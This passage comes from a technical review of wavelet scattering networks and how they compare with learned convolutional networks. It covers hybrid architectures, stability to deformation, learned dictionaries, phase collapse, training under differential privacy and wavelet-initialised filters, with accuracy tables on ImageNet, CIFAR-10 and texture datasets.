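The hybrid matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading learned network of 2012, with six learned layers instead of eight. AlexNet's filters cover large parts of the image from the early layers on, and Oyallon and colleagues were surprised that a network could do as well without relating distant parts of a photograph until its last layers. The result is weaker evidence for wavelets in particular, because SIFT followed by learned layers came within 1.3 points of AlexNet. However, the SIFT systems needed about 20,000 descriptors per image, while scattering used 196 positions.

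Because each input to the first learned layer has a known size and orientation, Oyallon and colleagues could work out what that layer had learned. They applied a Fourier transform to its weights along the orientations and found most of the energy at low frequencies, so the layer largely averages over neighbouring orientations. This makes its output less sensitive to local rotation. When they set 80% of the transformed weights to zero, without retraining, accuracy fell by only 2 points. The network had learned from data something close to the rotation averaging that Sifre and Mallat had built from a formula.

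They also measured how much the learned layers contributed on Caltech-101. A linear SVM reached 62.8% accuracy with the scattering coefficients alone. With the outputs of the first, second and third 1×1 layers, which were trained on ImageNet, it reached 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9%.

The second hybrid had a stronger learned part, a ResNet, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The averaging window was 8 pixels wide, and the learned layers received a 28 by 28 grid of coefficients.

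| Network | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering and 10-layer ResNet | 68.7 | 88.6 | 12.8 million |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 88.8 | 11.7 million |
| VGG-16 | 68.5 | 88.7 | 138 million |
| ResNet-200 | 78.3 | 94.2 | 64.7 million |

With only 10 learned layers, the hybrid almost equalled the accuracy of the 18-layer ResNet-18. Scattering therefore keeps enough information for this level of accuracy, even though it discards the phases and the fine positions of details. In that sense, the sentence that Bruna and Mallat deleted was right about early layers, at least up to this level of accuracy.

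The result does not show that learning can be reduced much overall. The hybrid has slightly more learned parameters than ResNet-18, because its remaining layers are wider. It also scored almost 10 points below ResNet-200, and Oyallon and colleagues did not report a deeper hybrid, which might have shown whether fixed early layers limit a stronger network. They also did not test other fixed filters, such as random ones, below the same ResNet, so it is unclear how much the result depends on wavelets. *PCANet* had made such comparisons for digits and textures.

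On CIFAR-10, the hybrid was less accurate than stronger networks. With all 50,000 training images it reached 93.1%, against 95.7% for the 16-layer wide ResNet it was based on and 96.0% for a 28-layer one. Its error rate was about 1.6 times that of the 16-layer network. Oyallon and colleagues noted that they had trained the hybrid with largely unchanged methods that others had spent years tuning for networks that start from pixels. This may explain some of the difference, but they did not test it. With an ordinary three-layer classifier on the scattering coefficients and no learned convolutions, accuracy was 84.7%.

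The hybrid was more accurate than the fully learned network when labelled images were scarce. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for small training sets, averaged over five random choices of images, with standard errors.

| Training images | Scattering and 12-layer wide ResNet | 16-layer wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9 ± 1.2 | 34.7 ± 0.8 |
| 500 | 54.7 ± 0.6 | 46.5 ± 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 ± 1.1 | 60.0 ± 1.8 |

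The advantage is clear at 100 and 500 images. At 1,000, the difference of 2 points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. On MNIST, too, scattering's lead was largest with the fewest training digits.

A hybrid also did well on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, reaching 76.0% accuracy when trained on 1,000 labelled images at a time. The best fully learned network trained only on labelled images reached 70.1%, even though its designers had used another 4,000 labelled images to tune its settings. The best method that also learned from STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled photographs reached 75.4%, so the fixed filters helped about as much as the unlabelled images did.

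### Does the theory describe learned networks?

Besides using scattering for classification, Bruna and Mallat stated in their abstract that its mathematics explains important properties of deep convolutional networks in general. The hybrid results do not settle whether this is true, because a fixed layer can do the same job as a learned one without working in the same way.

Mallat made a more limited claim in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016). He noted that the deformation bound does not depend on the modulus and also holds for the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is used in most learned networks. But he called scattering a restricted architecture that loses information. A scattering network filters each channel (the output of one earlier filter) separately, whereas a filter in a learned network sums its results across all the channels of the layer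 below.

To show what was lost, Mallat adjusted random noise until its coefficients up to order 2 matched those of a given picture, using an averaging window as wide as the image. For textures, the result looked like another sample of the same material. For a photograph of a motorcycle, it was very different from the original and lost the patterns a classifier would need. With a smaller window the reconstruction was good, but the coefficients then varied nearly as much as the pixels.

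Mallat proposed that learned networks extend the principle of scattering to other transformations. Early layers would handle shifts and rotations, and deeper ones would handle changes such as those between styles of chair. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun had already proposed this idea for unsupervised learning. At each layer the network must shrink differences within a class without merging separate classes. Mallat argued that standard wavelets cannot guarantee this separation, so the network needs filters adapted to the data instead. He did not show that trained networks contain such families of transformations. He called them a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters, because the training procedure never computes them, and described his account as only a framework.

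Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, were more sceptical. They wrote that scattering theory does not apply to widely used networks, because these connect their layers differently, use other kinds of pooling and nonlinearity, and above all learn their filters. To measure how stable learned networks are, they warped photographs by moving a few grid points at random, up to 10 pixels on ImageNet, and smoothly stretching the image between them. For each layer, they compared the change in output with the typical difference between its outputs for two unrelated photographs.

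Before training, networks that pool neighbouring values were less sensitive to warping than networks that don't. After training, the pooling networks had become more sensitive, and both kinds had nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. Pooling had made the networks too stable for the task, and training had to undo part of this. A scattering network cannot correct its layers this way because its filters are fixed.

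Ruderman and colleagues traced much of the learned stability to smoother filters, in which neighbouring numbers are similar. Such a filter acts roughly like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so small movements affect it less. Networks with random filters were also more stable when those filters were smooth. In an artificial task where every class consisted of warped copies of one MNIST digit, stronger warping led the network to learn smoother filters. Learned networks therefore get some of their stability from local averaging, as scattering does, but the amount depends on the task.

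These measurements did not show whether stability makes a network more accurate. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, addressed that question and found that stability to warping, taken alone, is only weakly related to accuracy. They obtained a much closer relation by comparing warping with random noise. If f(x) is the network's output for image x, x_τ the warped image, and η random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount as the warping, their measure is

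R = typical ‖f(x_τ) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

When R is 1, warping an image changes the output as much as noise does. R was close to 1 in untrained networks. Training reduced R to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern architectures, but left it near or above 1 in fully connected networks and in most tests of an early convolutional network by LeCun. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate was about 0.2 × √R, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. By this formula, R = 0.01 corresponds to an error rate of 2% and R = 0.04 to 4%.

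Petrini and colleagues attributed the difference between the two measures to how a network separates classes. An accurate network's output has to change sharply at the boundary between two classes, which makes it more sensitive to small changes in general. The network performs well if it remains largely insensitive to warping. This supports Bruna and Mallat's view that small deformations matter in image recognition, but not the idea that a good description of an image is simply one that changes little. Bruna and Mallat's theorem limits only the numerator of the fraction. The denominator measures sensitivity to noise, which a scattering network never magnifies, whereas the learned networks became more sensitive to noise as their training sets grew.

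The evidence is a correlation, so it does not prove that lowering R would make a given network more accurate, but it may explain the hybrid's advantage on small training sets. On CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues found that networks needed about 1,000 training images before R began to fall. The hybrid's lead became too small to distinguish from chance at roughly the same number of images. Wavelets may supply a tolerance to warping that a learned network cannot acquire from 100 or 500 images, although Petrini and colleagues did not measure R in a hybrid network.

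## Which parts have to be learned, 2019 to 2026

The hybrid networks of 2017 and 2018, which placed ordinary learned layers on top of fixed wavelets, worked well, but nobody could say exactly what the learned layers contributed. Later researchers replaced those layers with simpler parts whose purpose they could state, and measured how much accuracy each part added.

### One learned dictionary

In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) first tested plain scattering coefficients, averaged over 16-pixel windows, on ImageNet. A linear classifier using these coefficients ranked the correct class in its top five for 44.7% of photographs, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet. Zarka and colleagues attributed the gap to clutter and to differences in structure between objects of the same class.

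To remove this variation, they learned a dictionary of 2,048 typical patterns of scattering coefficients. At each position in a photograph, the network approximates the coefficients β by a sum of a few patterns. If the columns of a matrix D are the patterns and α lists how much of each to use, the network looks for the α, with no negative entries, that minimises

½ ‖β − Dα‖² + λ (α₁ + α₂ + … )

The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises the total amount of the patterns used. A large λ makes most entries of α exactly zero. Any part of β that resembles none of the patterns disappears. Training adjusts the patterns and λ to reduce classification errors, so the dictionary tends to keep what distinguishes the classes.

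The network finds α in 12 layers that all use the same D. Each layer compares the current sum of patterns with β, changes α to reduce the difference, subtracts a threshold, and sets negative entries to zero. The threshold falls from layer to layer, so the strongest patterns enter first. After training, about 4% of the entries of α were nonzero, and the difference between β and its approximation had about half the norm of β.

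The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The larger classifier has two hidden layers, like the one in AlexNet.

| Input to the classifier | Linear classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 44.7 | 65.3 |
| Amounts of each pattern, α | 73.7 | 81.0 |
| Approximation, Dα | – | 79.3 |
| AlexNet's own features | – | 79.1 |

The dictionary raised accuracy by 29 points with a linear classifier, but the system outperformed AlexNet only with the larger classifier. It also used a learned step to compress the coefficients before they reached the dictionary. Removing that step or replacing it with PCA lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

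The third row shows that most of the improvement came from what the dictionary removed. Dα is a simplified copy of β with the same number of values, yet using it instead of the scattering coefficients raised accuracy by 14 points. Zarka and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 83.7%, by giving the 12 layers a second learned matrix, but the result no longer minimised the expression above, so they could not explain it in the same way.

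### Learned mixing between fixed wavelets

The dictionary acts only after all the wavelet filtering and averaging. In *A Learnable ScatterNet* (2019), Cotter and Kingsbury instead put learned layers inside the scattering network. They suspected that its order-2 outputs miss the corners and curves that learned networks detect because it never combines the outputs of different wavelets. They kept the wavelets fixed and added a 1×1 convolution after each order to learn useful combinations of these outputs.

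With four ordinary learned layers on top, the mixing raised accuracy from 89.4% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. It added only about 0.1 million parameters to the original 2.6 million. Adding a small learned layer before the wavelets raised accuracy further, to 93.0% and 73.5%, though this network had 4.3 million parameters.

This was unexpected, because Bruna and Mallat had proposed scattering for the first layers. Cotter and Kingsbury therefore took a network with six learned layers and replaced one or two at a time with wavelets and mixing. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 training images, replacing the first layer lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 48.4%, while replacing the second and fourth raised it to 54.6%. The wavelets seemed to work best just after a learned layer, but the experiments did not show why.

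The network in Zarka, Guth and Mallat's *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) has no learned spatial filters. Each block applies the same small wavelets in eight directions, followed by a rectifier, and halves the resolution, so in the next block the same filters cover a region of the original image twice as wide. Between the wavelet steps, learned 1×1 convolutions combine the channels at each position, so only the fixed filters combine neighbouring positions.

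They also gave each part a statistical purpose. A linear classifier works well when the average outputs for different classes are far apart and the outputs within each class stay close to their average. The wavelets and rectifier move the averages apart. For example, suppose a wavelet's output varies around zero for two materials, with a standard deviation of 1 for one and 2 for the other. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier cannot use this output to tell the materials apart. The rectifier sets negative values to zero. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this raises the average to σ/√(2π), which is about 0.4 for the first material and 0.8 for the second.

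The learned layers then reduce the variation within each class. They convert the channels to a larger set of values, shrink every value towards zero by a fixed threshold, and convert the result back. This removes small values, much as the 2019 dictionary removes weak patterns, but it happens in every block and takes only one step.

The table gives error rates in percent. The ResNet has 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet.

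| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering, linear classifier | 27.7 | 73.0 | 54.1 |
| Learned mixing between wavelets | 12.8 | 42.3 | 20.5 |
| Learned mixing and thresholding | 7.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 |
| ResNet | 8.8 | 30.2 | 10.9 |

The full network slightly outperformed these ResNets while using fewer layers, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for ImageNet. Its best results came from a rectifier with a threshold, which can both separate the averages and reduce variation. Restricting the thresholding step to shrinking values kept these two tasks strictly separate but slightly reduced accuracy, with errors of 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 11.6% (top-5) on ImageNet.

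In 2017, Oyallon and colleagues had also used learned 1×1 convolutions, but only after the scattering network, and their top-5 error was 20.4%. Zarka and colleagues concluded from the difference that learning has to take place at every scale. But an 18-layer ResNet was a small network by 2020, and the deepest ResNets had about half its top-5 error. Zarka and colleagues' experiment did not show whether a network with fixed spatial filters could be as accurate as the deepest ResNets.

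A smaller experiment in the same work suggests why fixing the spatial filters hurts performance so little. When Zarka, Guth and Mallat had a two-layer network learn filters for patches of CIFAR-10 images, some of the filters were oscillating patterns at various orientations, which resemble wavelets. They noted that the first layers of deeper networks often contain such filters.

### Why discarding the phase matters

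The 2020 network used both a rectifier on wavelets and a threshold, so it was unclear which was essential. Guth (2022), in *Phase collapse in neural networks*, described two main theories of how networks bring images of one class together. In one, thresholds do this by removing small values, and in the other, the modulus does it by removing the effect of position. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, tested the two theories against each other.

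The difference between a threshold and the modulus is easiest to see with a striped animal that may stand anywhere in the photograph. At a given pixel, the wavelet output is a complex number A e^(iθ), where A is the strength of the stripes and the phase θ depends on their exact position. Over many photographs θ takes every value, so the outputs average to zero however strong the stripes are. A threshold that reduces A but keeps θ leaves that average at zero. The modulus keeps only A, whose average is higher for animals with strong stripes than for animals with none.

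Guth and colleagues found that networks that discard the phase reach the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, while networks that repeatedly apply thresholds but keep the phase do significantly worse. Guth described the successful design as having 11 layers, with no learned spatial filters or thresholds. Its only learned parts are the matrices that mix the channels.

The two-layer networks of 2020 had already shown a similar difference. On CIFAR-10, where objects appear in varying positions, the error was 28.1% with the absolute value, or modulus, and 34.8% with a threshold that keeps the sign. On MNIST, where every digit is centred, the errors were almost equal, at 1.3% and 1.4%. The modulus therefore makes the classes easier to separate, in addition to being stable to warping.

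### Training with privacy limits

All these networks learned from large labelled collections, where learned filters had the least trouble. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, examined a situation in which learning is much harder. Someone who has access to a trained network can sometimes work out details of its training data, which is a problem if the data are medical images. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the result of training. If A is the training procedure and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible trained networks,

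Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance, here 0.00001. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 3, which Tramèr and Boneh called a moderate limit, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 20.

The usual way to meet this requirement is to limit how much each image can influence a training step, then add random noise to the step. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that Tramèr and Boneh found with ε = 3 after trying many training settings. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

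| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering, linear classifier | 98.8 | 89.8 | 67.0 |
| Fixed scattering, learned network | 98.8 | 89.1 | 69.5 |
| Fully learned network | 98.2 | 86.2 | 59.2 |

On CIFAR-10, scattering with a linear classifier reached 59.5% accuracy even with its worst settings, slightly more than the fully learned network reached with its best settings. Without privacy limits, fully learned networks were more accurate on all three datasets.

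Tramèr and Boneh tested and rejected the explanation that scattering helps by leaving fewer parameters to learn. Having fewer parameters should help, because training adds noise to each one. On MNIST, however, the linear classifier on scattering coefficients had about 40,000 parameters and the fully learned network only 26,000. On CIFAR-10 the learned network was larger, but shrinking it to about the size of the linear classifier made little difference.

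They found that the cause was how fast the networks learned. Noise ruins training with large steps, so private training has to use steps about ten times smaller, which let the noise average out. It also cannot run for long, because every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Networks with scattering coefficients as input improved quickly even with small steps, with or without noise. A fully learned network improved too slowly to get far before the budget ran out.

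More data allows more training steps. Using extra images similar to those in CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh estimated that a fully learned network needs about ten times as much private data to overtake scattering. They also trained a linear classifier on features that another network had learned from public, unlabelled ImageNet photographs. This classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the stricter privacy limit ε = 2, far above the result for scattering.

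Asadian, Weidner and Jiang (2022), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning*, raised this figure to 94.9% and argued that learned features are better even when almost no public data is available. They pretrained a network on altered pieces of a single photograph, then trained a private classifier on its output. With ε = 3, the classifier reached 66.3% on CIFAR-10, a negligible improvement on the 66.1% they measured for scattering. Tramèr and Boneh had averaged 69.3% with scattering under the same limit. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, Asadian and colleagues reported a much larger improvement over scattering, 49.7% with ε = 2.

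Their one-photograph network also constrained its spatial filters, which were learned combinations of fixed cosine patterns. An ordinary ResNet pretrained on the same photograph reached only 56.3% on CIFAR-10. Further pretraining on 10,000 public images raised this to 66.8%, about level with their scattering result, and 50,000 images raised it to 71.5%. Pretraining therefore does better than scattering given enough public images, but with a single image, some kind of fixed filter was still useful.

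### Using wavelets as a starting point

A designer can compromise between fixed and learned filters by starting with wavelets and adjusting them during training. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, Gauthier and colleagues' parametric scattering networks (2022), every filter remains a Morlet wavelet, and training changes only its size, orientation, frequency and aspect ratio. Each filter therefore has four numbers to learn, compared with 50 for an unconstrained complex-valued filter of 5 by 5 pixels.

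Zhang and colleagues let training change more of their network. The network starts as an exact scattering transform, with the weights of its connections between channels set to zero. Training first fits a linear classifier to the fixed scattering coefficients, then adjusts all the parameters, including the individual filter values and the connections between nearby channels. An optional penalty, with strength λ, discourages the parameters from moving far from their starting values.

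Zhang and colleagues gave the penalty a theoretical basis by proving an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound grows roughly as R/√M, where R is the farthest the parameters may move from their starting values and M is the number of training images. It assumes that small changes to the parameters have only a limited effect on the output. Halving R gives about the same guarantee with a quarter as many images, so a good starting point should help most when data is scarce.

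They tested this on four image collections. DTD contains textures in 47 categories, EuroSAT shows land use from above, MINC-2500 contains materials in everyday scenes, and SuroTex is a large set of surface textures. They left out CUReT, the texture collection Bruna and Mallat used, because it is small and fixed scattering already does so well on it that adjusting the filters could hardly help.

The next table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over repeated runs. The randomly started network has the same design as the adjusted one. The 2020 design is the network by Zarka, Guth and Mallat, with fixed wavelets and learned mixing. None of the networks was pretrained on other images. The adjusted network's figures are for training without the penalty.

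| Collection and training images | Fixed scattering | Adjusted scattering | Random start | 2020 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 6 per class | 17.2 | 19.3 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 8–9 per class | 27.8 | 64.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 4 per class | 9.0 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
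| SuroTex, 1 per class | 34.7 | 60.1 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

With the fewest images, adjusted scattering had the highest average on every collection. Its lead over the 2020 design was large on DTD and EuroSAT. The lead was smaller than the usual variation between runs on MINC-2500 and only slightly larger than it on SuroTex, so chance could explain both. Starting from wavelets instead of random numbers helped more consistently. This advantage shrank with more data, but on DTD, the smallest collection, it was still 9 points with all the images.

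The results on MINC-2500 show the limits of adjusting wavelets. The 2020 design moved ahead at 1% of the training data and finished 12 points higher, even though its spatial filters were fixed. Fixed scattering reached only 40.6% accuracy and did hardly better on the training images, so more images would not have helped. For these photographs, combining channels seems to matter more than improving the wavelets. The comparison is inexact, because the 2020 design had 9.5 million parameters against 2.6 million and could combine channels more widely.

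The same freedom hurt performance on DTD, where the 2020 design classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 22% of the test images. On SuroTex it scored highest by less than a point, using 37 million parameters, about 330 times as many as the adjusted network.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the adjusted filters were still wavelets, because wavelet filters are what make the network interpretable. The numbers in a wavelet must sum to zero. The sums were clearly not zero for filters learned from a random start, but were much closer to zero for the typical adjusted filter. The adjusted filters also stayed closer to the best-matching Morlet wavelet than randomly started filters that had moved equally far during training.

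The penalty kept the filters closer to their original orientations, frequencies and widths, and the difference was substantial on every collection except EuroSAT. It also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on three of the four collections, but it usually lowered test accuracy. On all of MINC-2500, the strongest penalty reduced the gap from 20 points to 3 and lowered test accuracy from 57.2% to 50.0%. The most accurate networks were therefore usually the hardest to describe as scattering transforms, because their filters had changed more.
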